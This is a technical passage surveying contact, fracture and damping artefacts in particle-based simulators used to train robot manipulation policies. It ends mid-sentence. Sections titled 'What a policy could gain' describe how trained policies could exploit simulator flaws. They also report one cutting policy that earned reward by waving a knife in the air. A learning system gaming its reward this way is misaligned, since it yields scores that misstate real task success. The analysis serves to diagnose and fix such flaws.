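Stopping moving water takes a stiffer spring than holding standing water. Each particle has a mass *m* of 8 mg, and a single particle that lands at speed *v* on a spring of stiffness *k* sinks in by v√(m/k). At 2 m/s and k = 10 N/m that is 1.8 mm, so the particle goes through. Stopping it within 1 mm takes 32 N/m, about eight times the stiffness needed for standing water.

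But a spring also returns the energy it absorbs. At 32 N/m, the lone particle leaves the floor 1.6 milliseconds later at the same 2 m/s, while real water would spread across the bottom. Neighbouring particles and the blending on the grid absorb some of this bounce, but it was still noticeable in the *SoftMAC* tests (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), where raising *k* reduced leaks and made the rebound worse.

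Researchers in solid mechanics treat the spring stiffness as a numerical setting and test it. *An implicit octree-based adaptive Material Point Method* (2026) presses a rigid body onto an elastic cube and bases the spring stiffness on the cube's own stiffness, the area each particle covers and an adjustable factor. It then varies the factor and compares the final positions of the two surfaces. A spring chosen by testing a body at rest is too soft for a pour, as the numbers for the cup show.

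### Forecasting where particles will go

Liu and colleagues designed SoftMAC, a differentiable simulator, to avoid the trade-off between leaks and rebound. Its contact model predicts each particle's motion before the step is final:

1. The program computes the node velocities as if there were no wall and interpolates them to the particles. This is the forecast.
2. For each particle near the wall, it removes the part of the velocity perpendicular to the wall and reduces the sliding part by friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, a particle moving along the wall at 1 m/s and into it at 0.5 m/s keeps 0.9 m/s of sliding and loses the rest.
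3. It checks whether the particle would still end up inside the wall. If so, it adds enough velocity to bring the particle to the nearest permitted position.
4. It adjusts the node velocities so that interpolating them reproduces the corrected particle velocities as closely as possible.

The last step is a least-squares problem, because each node affects many particles and can't match all of them exactly. Liu and colleagues take a single step of gradient descent, which removes 83% of the squared mismatch on average. Because some mismatch remains, a particle can still get through occasionally.

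The comparison of the three models uses a two-dimensional scene in which a round container of liquid shakes left and right for 1,100 frames. The table shows how many particles were outside the container at the end for two wall thicknesses, given in the simulation's own units.

| Contact model | Leaked, wall 1/32 | Leaked, wall 1/64 | Unnatural rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid nodes | 449 | 5,998 | No |
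| Springs, k = 400 | 12 | 1,512 | No |
| Springs, k = 600 | 0 | 217 | Yes |
| Forecast | 0 | 3 | No |

Halving the wall's thickness made the grid model leak thirteen times as many particles and made both spring settings fail. The forecast model took 7% to 21% more computing time than the others. Pouring quickly into a thin glass is a more relevant test for robots, but Liu and colleagues compare the models on it only in pictures. In those pictures, the grid model leaks severely, the springs let a few particles through, and the forecast model does best.

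They also write that the contact models in PlasticineLab, FluidLab, ManiSkill2 and DexDeform, a simulator for a humanlike robot hand, suffer from penetration and unnatural rebound. They tested these types of contact model as baselines for their own method, and the measurements support the claim. They did not measure how much each of the four benchmarks leaks with its own tools, cell sizes and spring constants, and a thick-walled bucket may hold its contents well in any of them.

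### Contact methods from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly calculates all the contact forces together instead of correcting each particle separately. *A Convex Formulation of Material Points and Rigid Bodies with GPU-Accelerated Async-Coupling* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2025) finds the velocities after contact by minimizing a function with a single minimum, so the solver always converges to the same answer. The paper compares this method with ManiSkill2's on an elastic cube held up by friction between two panels, each pressing with 10 N. Both methods converged to the correct pressing force and upward friction, but in ManiSkill2's method the sideways friction oscillated rapidly, even with time steps a tenth as long.

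Even with that accuracy, particles can still pass through a tool. Yu and colleagues check for contact only at the start of each substep, using the tool's position from the start of the longer time step. They acknowledge that a rigid body can pass through a thin layer of particles without the simulation detecting contact. Their dough-rolling scene uses a 10-millisecond step, so a tool moving at 0.5 m/s would jump 5 mm at a time. They shortened the step to 2 milliseconds to fold a T-shirt.

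Ménager and Carpentier find contact more precisely. Each of their particles carries a small tetrahedron that deforms with the material, and the program checks where tetrahedra meet, so it can locate a contact inside a cell. Each object also has its own grid, which keeps the velocities of two objects from blending by accident. The program then solves for contact forces that can only push, and only where the surfaces aren't separating, so no spring constant needs tuning. This takes more computation. For a cube dropping onto a floor, the solver averaged 274 to 613 iterations per step, depending on the settings, and met its tolerance in 72% to 85% of the steps. Their seven scenes include sliding cubes and a soft finger rubbing a surface, but no liquid in a thin cup.

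### Blades and the two sides of a cut

A blade is thinner than any practical grid cell, so material on its two sides shares grid nodes and moves partly together. *BladeMaster* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated arm that cuts a slice from a soft cylinder, withdraws the knife and slides it under the slice to lift it. With ordinary shared nodes, the surrounding material rises with the slice, even though the knife has cut all the way through.

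BladeMaster prevents this by permanently recording which side of the cut each particle is on when the blade passes it. Particles on opposite sides no longer share velocities at the nodes, but particles that the blade hasn't reached still share velocities with both sides, so the uncut part holds together. A separate contact rule treats particles as small spheres and stops the cut faces from sinking into each other.

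That paper compares BladeMaster with CRESSim-MPM, a 2025 surgical simulator that uses the signed distance to the blade both to separate the two sides and to resolve contact. Halfway through a cut with a 0.5 mm blade, the gap was 0.65 mm wide in BladeMaster and 4.06 mm in CRESSim-MPM. After two cuts, the middle piece had lost 0.5% of its volume in BladeMaster and 8.7% in CRESSim-MPM. Pushing only the left piece moved all three pieces in CRESSim-MPM. The paper also states that BladeMaster's contact method doesn't strictly prevent the tool and material from penetrating each other.

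### Walls made of SPH particles

SPH programs often count the immobile boundary particles that line a wall when they sum the density of nearby water. This raises the computed density of water near the wall, and the resulting pressure pushes the water away.

Water can leak through a wall when the wall's boundary particles are too far apart. With boundary particles 5 mm apart and a kernel reach of 10 mm, a water particle that crosses the wall midway between four of them gets as much density from the wall as one that crosses directly over a boundary particle. If the boundary particles are 8 mm apart, perhaps because someone enlarged the cup without adding any, a water particle crossing at the midpoint gets only 30% as much density as it would at 5 mm spacing.

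A thin wall is also weak because it has room for only one layer of 5 mm particles. If each boundary particle counts as much as a water particle and the program sets negative pressure to zero, a lone drop gets no push until it is within a millimetre of that layer. The drop's density peaks at about 2% above the rest density. At a sound speed of 14 m/s, that stops a drop moving at roughly 0.3 m/s, but faster drops go through. A second layer 5 mm behind the first would raise the limit above 2 m/s. Some programs instead give the boundary particles extra weight. Water particles packed together build up more pressure than a lone drop, so most of the water may stay in the cup while stray drops escape.

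The kernel also extends through the wall. Two water particles on either side of a 2 mm wall can be 5 mm apart, well within the kernel's range. If a robot lowers a cup into a basin, the water inside the cup and the water outside it can push on each other through the plastic unless the program excludes those pairs of particles.

Fast particles can move from one side of a wall to the other in a single time step. For 5 mm particles, the usual limit on movement per step equals the thickness of a 2 mm wall. In a position-based fluid simulation with steps of 0.016 seconds, water falling at 2 m/s moves 32 mm per step. If the program checks only where a particle is at the end of the step, it misses the collision because the particle is already in open space beyond the wall. Checking the whole line between the old and new positions prevents this, provided that the line is measured relative to the cup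 when the cup is moving. Xian and colleagues report that FleX's position-based solver is generally considered too inaccurate to simulate contact between solids and fluids faithfully, though they don't measure its accuracy themselves.

### Tools that meet no resistance

In one-way contact, the tool pushes the material, but the simulator doesn't apply the opposite force to the tool. According to Liu and colleagues, PlasticineLab, FluidLab and DexDeform work this way, while ManiSkill2 and SoftMAC also apply the opposite force to the tool. The FleX scenes of Zhang and colleagues are one-way too.

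In PlasticineLab, the policy sets the tool's velocity within fixed limits, and the tool moves at that velocity whatever is in front of it. The reward depends on how well the material matches the target shape and how close the tool is to the material, with no term for force. Pressing a 20 cm square plate into dough that yields at 10,000 Pa takes at least 400 N, about the weight of a 40 kg load. Many robot arms can't supply that, but in this kind of simulator the policy is penalized no more for the press than for moving the plate through air.

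Returning the force doesn't always fix the problem, because the contact model can make that force too small. With the springs described above, a blade 0.5 mm thick can push on each particle with at most *k* times 0.25 mm, which is 0.0025 N at *k* = 10 N/m. A cut 3 cm wide has about 15 particles under the edge, so the total is under 0.04 N, and much of it points sideways. BladeMaster's settings for banana correspond to a cutting force of about 2 N over the same width, before counting friction or the force needed to squash the fruit. The blade would therefore pass through the springs' resistance almost freely, even though the contact is two-way.

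BladeMaster calculates resistance from the work needed to separate each particle. A simulated 100-gram knife dropped onto a soft block turns and drifts as it cuts, and with a blunter setting it stops partway. Yang and colleagues compared the simulated resistance with the joint torques of a real robot making one vertical cut through a banana. The forces were of similar size until the knife reached the board, and averaging 20 runs or using finer particles improved the match. The test covers only one cut in one fruit, but it does check the resistance force, which one-way simulators leave out.

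In Feng and Luan's *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* (2026), the simulated arm holds its knife only by friction, so the knife slips and the cut fails if the material pushes back too hard. However, the reward's effort penalties depend on joint speed, so a slow, forceful push incurs little penalty as long as the grip holds.

### What a policy could gain

The gains described here follow from how the contact models work, and trained policies have not necessarily used them.

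A simulated spoon could fill through its floor. If the floor is 2 mm thick and its contact springs have a stiffness of 10 N/m, particles pass through when they hit it faster than about 1.1 m/s. A policy could plunge the spoon down into a bowl of water faster than that, let water come up through the floor, and then lift slowly. The floor would hold a spoonful 1 cm deep, because water at rest sinks only 0.04 mm into it. The policy would learn to stab instead of scoop, and a real spoon moved this way would splash and come up nearly empty.

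An optimizer can also exploit rebound. If simulated liquid bounces off surfaces like rubber balls, a search may find that throwing water against the far wall of a sink is a good way to get it into a cup. Raising *k* to stop a leak would make this exploit easier.

A policy or optimizer can also benefit when a simulated tool moves material without touching it. With 5 mm grid cells, simulated chopsticks might lift a rope of dough while their surfaces are still a few millimetres away from it, whereas real chopsticks in the same position would not grip it.

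Spilled liquid can go uncounted when particles pass through the table. ManiSkill2's pouring task requires the liquid level to be within 4 mm of a line on the beaker and fewer than 100 particles to have spilled. Each particle represents 0.06 or 0.12 ml, so the spill limit is about 6 or 12 ml. If a program counts only particles lying on the table, a policy could learn to pour carelessly over a spot where they sink in or fall through. The liquid level requirement wouldn't prevent this if the bottle held more water than needed to reach the line.

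In cutting, a reward based on a particle count can favor destroying material. Feng and Luan's program removes particles that the blade has separated, and their tofu reward increases as the policy clears a 3 cm band around the cutting plane. A real knife removes almost no material. A policy could raise its score by moving the blade from side to side to widen the slot, although a separate, larger bonus for splitting the block into exactly two pieces discourages this. Feng and Luan do report a policy that collected reward without cutting. It copied the arm motions of a scripted demonstration while waving the knife in the air, because one term rewarded resemblance to the demonstration. The flaw was in the reward, not the contact model, and they fixed it by applying that term only when the knife tip was less than 10 cm above the block.

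## Why does simulated dough tear where real dough would stretch?

Dough simulated with MPM can tear without being cut because its particles pull on each other only through the grid nodes they share. When stretching moves them too far apart to share any nodes, the dough separates. Engineers call this numerical fracture. In *Simulation and Visualization of Ductile Fracture with the Material Point Method*, Wang, Ding and colleagues treat it as an error because it depends on particle density and grid resolution, not on the material's properties.

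### The stretch at which particles separate

With the standard quadratic weights, each particle interacts with its nearest node along each axis and the one on either side. Two particles in a row therefore share a node as long as their nearest nodes are at most two cells apart. They lose their last shared node when the gap between them reaches two to three cells, depending on how they line up with the nodes.

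A row of particles separates when the gaps between them reach two to three grid cells. If the particles start half a cell apart, this happens when the row is stretched to four to six times its original length. If they start a quarter of a cell apart, it happens at 8 to 12 times. These ranges don't depend on the dough's stiffness, yield limit or fracture strength. A stiffer dough takes more force to stretch, but it separates at the same length. The table gives the separation range for regularly spaced particles and the number of particles in a 10 cm cube of dough on a 5 mm grid.

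| Particles per cell | Starting distance, in cells | Stretch at separation | Particles in the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 4 to 6 | 64,000 |
| 27 | 1/3 | 6 to 9 | 216,000 |
| 64 | 1/4 | 8 to 12 | 512,000 |

As two particles move apart, the connection between them weakens before it ends. Suppose one particle sits exactly on a node and another lies two cells to its right. Each puts an eighth of its mass on the node between them. When they are 2.4 cells apart, the second particle puts only 0.5% of its mass on that node, and the force its stress exerts there is a fifth of what it was at two cells. At 2.5 cells, the second particle contributes no mass or force to that node.

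Bakers check bread dough by pulling a piece into a sheet so thin that light shows through it. A piece that starts 2 cm thick and ends half a millimetre thick has stretched to about 6.3 times its original width in both directions. In a simulation, particles that began half a grid cell apart are then 3.2 cells apart, so the sheet is just disconnected points. Many programs do somewhat better because they place particles at random, so particles from different layers of the sheet fill one another's gaps. The sheet then tears wherever the random placement left the fewest particles.

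Refining the grid makes dough tear sooner unless the user also adds particles. Halving the cell size is a reasonable way to reduce leaks through a cup, but with the same particles it also halves the stretch at which dough tears. When Wang and colleagues simulated twisting a cube with different particle counts and cell sizes, the cubes with fewer particles per cell had fractured more by the same frame.

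Numerical fracture probably explains a result from a 2021 comparison of soft-body simulators. Researchers dropped a soft model of the cartoon robot Baymax onto the ground. In the MPM solver of DiffTaichi, a toolkit for differentiable simulation, the arms came off after the collision and particles scattered. In the researchers' own mesh-based simulator, a version without a skeleton stretched at the arms and collapsed at the legs but stayed in one piece. In a similar test, a soft ball tore apart a cloth made of MPM particles. The researchers did not vary the grid or the particle count, so they did not isolate the cause.

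### Separate pieces that stick together

The grid also joins pieces of material that should be separate. When two lumps of dough come within two to three cells of each other, their nearest particles start to share nodes. MPM handles collisions this way, and Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage because the program doesn't have to treat contact between fragments separately. But when the lumps move apart while they still share nodes, the grid velocity changes across the gap from one lump's velocity to the other's, and the program treats that change as stretching. The particles on the two faces come under tension and pull the lumps back together.

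On a 5 mm grid, separate pieces of dough can pull on each other across a gap of 10 to 15 mm. If the dough yields at 10,000 Pa and a tenth of that stress acts across a 10 cm² face, the pull is 1 N, enough to lift a 100-gram lump that nothing is touching. A knife 1 mm thick leaves a much narrower gap, so ordinary MPM tends to rejoin the dough behind the blade. BladeMaster prevents this by permanently recording which side of the cut each particle is on.

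Pieces can also merge during rendering. Renderers usually show MPM material by wrapping a surface around the particles, and Wang and colleagues point out that this can reconnect parts that are merely close together. That matters for a policy that observes rendered images and for a score that counts pieces from the surface.

### Noise when particles cross between cells

Early versions of MPM used linear weights, which fall in a straight line from each node to the next. These weights involve only two nodes along each axis, but their slope changes sign at every node. The force that a particle exerts on a node depends on that slope, so the force suddenly reverses when the particle crosses the node.

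In dough at rest under a uniform pressure of 1,000 Pa, with 5 mm cells and two particles per cell along a column 5 mm wide, the particles on either side of a node push on it equally. If one particle crosses over and none takes its place, one particle remains on the left and three are on the right. The net force on the node is then 0.025 N, although the pressure is still uniform. Because the node's mass is only about 140 mg, it accelerates at roughly 180 m/s², eighteen times gravity, until its neighbours respond. This error, called cell-crossing noise, can shake particles apart or move material that should be still.

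Robotics codes use quadratic weights mainly because their slope changes smoothly, so the force doesn't jump. According to *MPM Lite* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the drawbacks are that each particle affects more nodes and the exact position of a wall becomes ambiguous.

### Keeping stretched dough in one piece

The simplest remedy is to use more particles. Feng and colleagues write that practical simulations often need more than 20 particles per cell to suppress numerical fracture. With 20 per cell in a regular layout, the material doesn't separate until a stretch of about 5.4 to 8.1. The extra particles require more computation, especially in implicit solvers, which loop over all the particles many times in each step.

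*MPM Lite* reduces this computation by moving the force calculation off the particles. Each particle passes its mass, momentum and stress to the centres of nearby cells, the solver works only with the grid, and the grid then passes the result back to the particles. In a test that twisted a toy with 24 particles per cell, this ran up to 15.9 times as fast as ordinary implicit MPM. But a particle still affects three nodes along each axis through the cell centres, so two particles still stop interacting when they are two to three cells apart.

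Resampling adds particles only where the material has thinned. The program must then decide what deformation to give particles that replace others. Feng and colleagues found that averaging the old particles' deformation matrices leads to non-physical forces and instability. For example, if two bits of dough have rotated 45 degrees in opposite directions without deforming, the average of their matrices describes a piece that has shrunk to 71% of its size in both directions, so the program would wrongly make it push outwards. Copying one particle's matrix to the new particles avoids this problem, but merging particles later brings it back.

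Another remedy is to connect the particles with a mesh at the start and compute each element's deformation from the positions of its corners. The elements then hold the particles together however far apart they are. Wang and colleagues pulled a cube this way, on a grid so fine that it had about one particle per cell, and the mesh prevented the numerical fracture. The simulation took 0.6 seconds per frame, the same as ordinary MPM. However, the user needs a good-quality mesh, and kneading would tangle it. Some programs get a similar effect without a mesh by always computing the grid weights from the initial shape. This works better for a jelly that springs back than for dough, whose neighbouring particles change as it folds.

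Wider kernels keep particles in contact for longer. A cubic kernel covers four nodes along each axis instead of three, so particles lose contact at a gap of three to four cells. However, each particle affects 64 nodes instead of 27. Feng and colleagues also review methods that give each particle its own area. In one, convected particle domain interpolation (CPDI), that area stretches with the material, so neighbouring areas can stay in contact as the dough lengthens.

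A wider kernel also makes false merging worse, and adding particles does not prevent it. A stretched strand and the facing edges of two separate lumps can be identical on the grid, because both can have particles two cells apart. A program can treat them differently only if it stores further information, such as a mesh or a label for each side of a cut.

### Fracture as a property of the material

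Resampling and meshes hold dough together indefinitely, so a simulator that uses either needs a separate rule for when the dough breaks. Wang and colleagues weaken the material as it deforms permanently. When the stress on a piece exceeds its strength, the program reduces the stress to match the strength, then lowers the strength in proportion to the strain it removed. Once the strength reaches zero, the program sets the stiffness to zero too. They can apply this rule to tension, shear or both.

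CD-MPM, a 2019 method, stores a damage value *d* on each particle, from 0 for intact material to 1 for a complete crack. The stress in the material is

(1 − d)² × (tensile part) + (compressive part)

with shear counted in the tensile part. Cracked material therefore still resists squeezing but not pulling or sliding. The damage changes according to

η × (rate of change of d) = 2(1 − d)H − (G/ℓ)d + Gℓ∇²d

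*H* is the largest tensile energy per unit volume that the material has stored so far, *G* is the energy needed to create a unit area of crack, ℓ sets the width of the damaged band, and η is a small viscosity. Stored energy raises the damage *d*, the second term opposes that increase, and the last term spreads damage over the width of the band. The program prevents *d* from decreasing, so cracks don't heal.

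When a uniformly stretched piece settles, *d* equals x/(1 + x), where x = 2Hℓ/G. Tofu with a stiffness of 200,000 Pa, a crack energy G of, say, 10 J/m² and a band width ℓ of 5 mm reaches *d* = 0.5 at a strain of about 10%, where it keeps a quarter of its tensile stiffness. The material's properties therefore determine where it breaks, which is not true of numerical fracture.

The grid still affects when the tofu cracks. The damaged band has to be several cells wide for the grid to resolve it, so a coarse grid needs a large ℓ. With ℓ at 20 mm, the tofu reaches d = 0.5 at a strain of 5% instead of 10%, unless the user raises the crack energy *G* to compensate. A damage value also doesn't prevent numerical fracture. That hardly matters for tofu, which cracks long before its particles lose contact, but bread dough should survive stretches at which the grid has already separated it.

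### Training policies to cut tofu and peanut brittle

Feng and Luan combined this damage model with reinforcement learning in their October 2026 simulator, MG-CD-MPM. Solving the damage equation over the whole grid takes too long for training, so they solve it only in a box that moves with the knife. With their default box, the damage differed from the full solution by 0.65%, and on their largest test grid the solver was 45 times as fast. When a particle's damage passes a threshold, the program labels it as separated, and particles on opposite sides of the crack stop sharing nodes, which prevents false merging.

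Damage cannot grow outside the box, so a crack can never run far ahead of the blade. A thin slab of real peanut brittle, however, often snaps well away from where someone presses on it.

The tofu policy, trained on 64 copies of the scene at once, reached a mean return of about 328. A script that lowered, held and raised the knife reached about 325, so learning added almost nothing. The policy also removed about 2,600 particles per episode, roughly a seventh of the block's approximately 19,000 if both figures describe the same setting. The return doesn't show how often the block ended in two pieces.

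Other settings make the tofu result hard to interpret. The grid cells are 4 cm wide, so without labels or removal the two halves would share nodes until they were 8 to 12 cm apart, yet the policy earns reward for clearing a band only 3 cm wide. The program updates the tofu once every 20 milliseconds, and in that time a pressure wave in tofu of that stiffness crosses about ten cells. Feng and Luan describe their solver as explicit, and explicit solvers normally become unstable if the wave crosses more than one cell per update, so the published settings are probably incomplete.

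The knife also meets little resistance. Feng and Luan measured the force on it during scripted cuts, and in 95% of the steps it was at most about 0.5 N, the weight of 50 grams. The knife was in the air for some of those steps, but BladeMaster's settings imply about 2 N for a 3 cm cut in a banana.

For peanut brittle, Feng and Luan dropped most of the reward they had used for tofu because, they explain, a policy could in principle score on its main terms through "raw particle-deactivation artefacts" as well as through real damage. The new reward gives 0.1 for every particle the program deactivates, minus small penalties for distance and joint speed. They argue that this ties success to the damage model. It does make clear what the policy is rewarded for, but a policy that crushes the whole slab scores higher than one that splits it cleanly. They do not report the brittle policy's return.

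Feng and Luan's most useful experiment compares two rules for separation. In the full version, material parts when its damage is high enough, and it contains a tougher region that the policy can't observe. In the simplified version, material parts wherever the blade passes. They trained three policies on each version and tested all six on both. Every policy cut 100% of the target plane in the simplified version. In the full version, the policies trained on it cut 85% on average and succeeded in all three runs, while those trained on the simplified version cut 77% and succeeded in two of three. This is consistent with free separation teaching a policy to underestimate resistance. But the difference in success is a single run, and the coverage of the policies trained on the simplified version varied by 13 percentage points. The knife in this test was also fixed to the arm and couldn't slip.

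Feng and Luan have not tested any of these policies on a physical robot. A robot would also lack one of the policies' usual inputs, the share of particles that remain.

### Where the cut comes from in other simulators

*TopoCut* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a robot cuts an object into slices, sticks or dice. The program marks a particle as damaged when its volume changes by more than a set amount. With the published thresholds and a sensitivity exponent of 1, the limits are 2.5% for shrinking and 1% for expanding. Dough that narrows as it stretches to four times its length keeps its volume, so the program doesn't mark it as damaged, though it does mark dough that is squeezed hard. For some materials, a fall in yield strength also counts as damage.

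Once damage appears, TopoCut tracks the knife's path, removes that path from the object's computed shape, and then counts the pieces, so that pieces still lying side by side don't count as one. The blade's path therefore largely determines where the object divides. The knife moves straight down with small, rapid oscillations to ensure clean separation, and the program can push the pieces apart afterwards.

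*CulinaryCut-VLAP* (Koh, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Damage grows only close to the blade, and only while the contact is strong enough, the approach is fast enough and the stroke is downward. Damage lowers the stiffness, and a small extra "tip force" separates the material on either side of the edge. Unlike most simulators, the method also rescales the width of the damage zone and the speed threshold when the grid changes, so that cuts behave similarly at different resolutions.

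Under these rules, a sideways stroke alone does no damage, although real knives cut many foods more easily with a sawing motion. Koh and colleagues' program also resets a particle's volume to its original value if it leaves a safe range, which removes the pressure that had built up. A hard press could therefore squash fruit with less resistance than it should meet.

To check realism, the paper made the simulated food nine times as stiff, and the peak force on the knife rose only from 70 N to 77 N. The paper treats this increase as evidence of realistic behaviour, but such a small rise suggests that something other than the food's stiffness, perhaps the impact itself, sets most of the force. The check compares only simulations, with no measurements from a real knife.

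A policy has little to gain from any of this in the benchmark, because the score doesn't depend on whether the fruit came apart cleanly. A cut succeeds if it is within a tenth of the object's length of the target and the blade has the right orientation.

### What a policy could gain

Suppose two grippers have to divide a lump of dough and are scored on the number of pieces. If only the 4 cm of dough between the grippers stretches, and its particles start half a cell apart, the simulated dough separates when that section is 16 to 24 cm long. A policy can learn to pull the lump apart in one quick motion, while a real elastic dough might stretch into a long strand and spring back. If the particles start a quarter of a cell apart, the dough doesn't separate until the section is 32 to 48 cm long, so replaying the same pull with more particles would expose the exploit.

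Rolling dough from 2 cm to 2 mm thick in a single direction makes it ten times as long, and a simulated sheet whose particles start half a cell apart tears well before that. If the score measures how much of the table the dough covers on a coarse map, a policy can raise its score by rolling too far, since a torn sheet with narrow gaps still fills every square of the map. If the score penalizes holes, the policy might instead learn to turn the dough between passes, so that the dough stretches to only 3.2 times its original length in each direction and stays whole. Like the slow pour into the leaking cup, this isn't exploitation, because turning is also sound practice with real dough.

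False merging could help a policy that has to join or move pieces. In a simulation with a 5 mm grid, a robot could place two lumps 1 cm apart and lift both by lifting one. In a cutting task, false merging usually lowers the score, and a policy may respond by pushing the halves much further apart than necessary.

None of these cutting or fracture papers reports a policy that benefited from numerical fracture or false merging. Feng and Luan's remark about deactivated particles comes closest, but it describes a possibility rather than a policy they observed.

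Optimizers have exploited errors in a learned model of fracture. In *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Material Estimation in Food Fracture Simulation*, Ramlal, Chen and Zelek (2026) searched for the nine material settings that make a simulated orange peel in a desired way. Each run of their MPM simulator took about 156 seconds, so they trained neural networks on 2,000 runs to predict the result. Searches using the less accurate networks found settings that scored well with the network but worse in the simulator, which the researchers attribute to exploitation of the network. Their simulator gave identical results in five repeated runs, so they could conclude that the whole difference came from the network. They treated the simulator as the truth, so the experiment could not show whether a search had exploited the simulator itself.

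## Why do simulated liquids lose motion too quickly?

Water in a real mug keeps rocking for several seconds after the mug stops. In many simulators it settles much sooner, because the program averages the velocities of neighbouring particles at every time step. The averaging removes differences in velocity, so the water behaves like a thicker liquid. A robot policy can then score well even if it pours too fast or carries the mug jerkily, because the waves that would spill real water die out before they reach the rim.

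### How the grid averages velocity

The loss is easiest to calculate for the particle-in-cell (PIC) transfer. Researchers used PIC to simulate compressible fluids in the 1960s, according to *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026). It passes velocities from particles to grid nodes and back using the same kind of weighted averages as the MPM step described earlier. *An angular momentum conserving Affine-Particle-In-Cell method* (2016) attributes PIC's excessive damping to this double averaging.

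Suppose one node on a line moves at 1 m/s while all the others are still, the particles are evenly spread, and the weights are linear. After one transfer to the particles and back, with no forces acting, the node moves at 2/3 m/s and its two neighbours at 1/6 m/s each. Total momentum is unchanged, but half of the kinetic energy is gone.

Viscosity spreads velocity in the same way, so the loss has an equivalent viscosity. A round trip moves a sixth of the velocity one cell to the left and a sixth one cell to the right, so the mean squared distance it spreads is Δx²/3, where Δx is the cell size. A liquid with kinematic viscosity ν spreads velocity by a mean squared distance of 2νΔt in a time step Δt. Setting the two equal gives

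ν = Δx² / (6Δt)

With 4 mm cells and a time step of 0.0001 seconds, this viscosity is about 0.027 m²/s. Real water's viscosity is about 0.000001 m²/s, so the simulated water is about 27,000 times too viscous and flows more slowly than honey. The quadratic weights in most robotics codes average over a wider area, which raises the viscosity to Δx²/(4Δt), or 0.04 m²/s.

Shorter time steps make this worse, because the program loses a fixed share of the motion in each step, however short the step is. Raising the artificial sound speed from 3 to 14 m/s reduces compression but requires steps nearly five times as short, so it also raises PIC's viscosity nearly fivefold.

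PIC also slows rotation that real viscosity wouldn't. A lump of dough that spins as it falls soon stops turning in a PIC simulation, while a real lump keeps spinning, however thick the dough is.

### Transferring only the changes

In the fluid-implicit-particle method (FLIP), which Brackbill and Ruppel published in 1986, each particle keeps its own velocity and adds only the velocity change that forces cause at nearby grid nodes, so no motion is lost when no force acts. *A semi-implicit double-point Material Point Method for both free-surface flow and seepage* cites earlier work showing that FLIP doesn't dissipate energy in MPM.

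FLIP's weakness is noise. If two particles at almost the same spot move in opposite directions at 1 m/s, their average at the grid is zero, so the grid computes no correction and both particles keep their velocities indefinitely. Ding, Shinar and Schroeder (2019) point out in *Affine particle in cell method for MAC grids and fluid simulation* that there are usually many more particles than grid nodes, so many such patterns are possible. A FLIP liquid can come to rest while its particles still store nonzero velocities. The harm is limited because FLIP moves particles with the averaged grid velocity, not their own, but the noise is a bigger problem in materials such as dough, whose stress depends on their history.

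Many programs therefore blend the two methods. *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* credits the blend to Bridson and Zhu, in *Animating Sand as a Fluid*. *A Robust Compressible APIC/FLIP Particle Grid Method with Conservative Resampling* (2026) writes it as

v = (1 − α) v_PIC + α v_FLIP

where α is the share of FLIP. With 99% FLIP and 1% PIC, the viscosity is 1% of the PIC value. For the 4 mm cells above and linear weights that is 0.00027 m²/s, still 270 times the viscosity of water.

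Van Halder, Sanderse and Koren (2021), in *Intrusive deconvolutional neural networks for enhancing PIC/FLIP solutions*, describe using this error on purpose. Instead of computing viscosity separately, the user chooses the PIC share that produces the desired amount:

PIC share = 6Δt ν / Δx², up to a limit of 1

Glycerine, which is about 1,100 times as viscous as water, needs a PIC share of 4% on this grid. Water needs 0.004%, which is too little to suppress much of the noise. The approach therefore suits thick liquids better than thin ones.

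The effect of the blend also depends on the time step, as *A hybrid material-point spheropolygon-element method for solid and granular material interaction* (2019) notes. If an engineer makes the step ten times shorter to stop a leak and keeps the PIC share at 1%, the liquid becomes ten times as viscous. A policy trained before the change may then fail because of the higher viscosity.

### Keeping local rotation and shear

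The affine particle-in-cell method (APIC) averages in both directions as PIC does, but each particle also carries a matrix *C* that records how the velocity varies around it. When a particle passes its velocity to a grid node, the program first uses *C* to adjust the velocity for the distance between them. This preserves steady rotation and shear, where velocity changes at a constant rate across space. In a small eddy, that rate changes within a few cells, and APIC still averages this variation away. The moving-least-squares form, MLS-MPM, uses the same velocity transfer and so has the same transfer losses.

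Ding and colleagues calculated these losses by treating repeated trips between grid and particles as a filter on swirls of different sizes. PIC's loss per trip falls with the square of the cell size, and APIC's with the fourth power. Halving both the cell size and the time step therefore makes a swirl lose motion about half as fast with PIC and about an eighth as fast with APIC. They also note that APIC, unlike FLIP, loses energy even as the time step shrinks to zero.

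The same kind of calculation gives the time a swirl takes to lose half its speed. The table assumes 4 mm cells, 0.0001-second steps, quadratic weights, evenly spread particles and no friction at the walls.

| Transfer | Time to halve, 4 cm swirl | Time to halve, 8 cm swirl |
|---|---|---|
| PIC | 0.0014 s | 0.0056 s |
| 99% FLIP, 1% PIC | 0.14 s | 0.6 s |
| APIC or MLS-MPM | 0.07 s | 1 s |
| FLIP | No loss from the transfer | No loss from the transfer |
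| Water's real viscosity | 56 s | 225 s |

APIC preserves motion much better than PIC, but in this example a 4 cm swirl still dies out about 900 times faster than it would in water. APIC damps that swirl, which is only ten cells wide, faster than the 1% blend does, though it damps the 8 cm swirl more slowly. A robot pouring into a cup 5 cm wide works mostly with small swirls. APIC's loss also builds up with the number of steps, so steps short enough for water's real sound speed would cut the 0.07 seconds to less than a thousandth of a second.

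*A semi-implicit double-point Material Point Method for both free-surface flow and seepage* advises extra care with the whole PIC family, including APIC. For sand, *Three-dimensional granular flow continuum modeling via material point method* (2021) describes the remaining loss of motion as "numerical friction", which could make a simulated slide stop sooner than it should for its friction coefficient. It proposes storing more detail about the velocity around each particle, which can make the transfer lossless but takes more memory and computation.

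Robotics researchers often cite low dissipation as a reason for choosing a method. Koh and colleagues chose MLS-MPM for their food-cutting simulator partly for this reason. Feng and colleagues designed their faster transfer to match APIC with quadratic weights, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the cell size, so it probably damps motion about as much as APIC does.

### Damping without a grid

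SPH has no grid to average velocities, but most SPH programs add artificial viscosity to calm the pressure waves and particle noise that soft water produces. In Monaghan's common form, the program adds an extra repulsion between two particles that are approaching each other:

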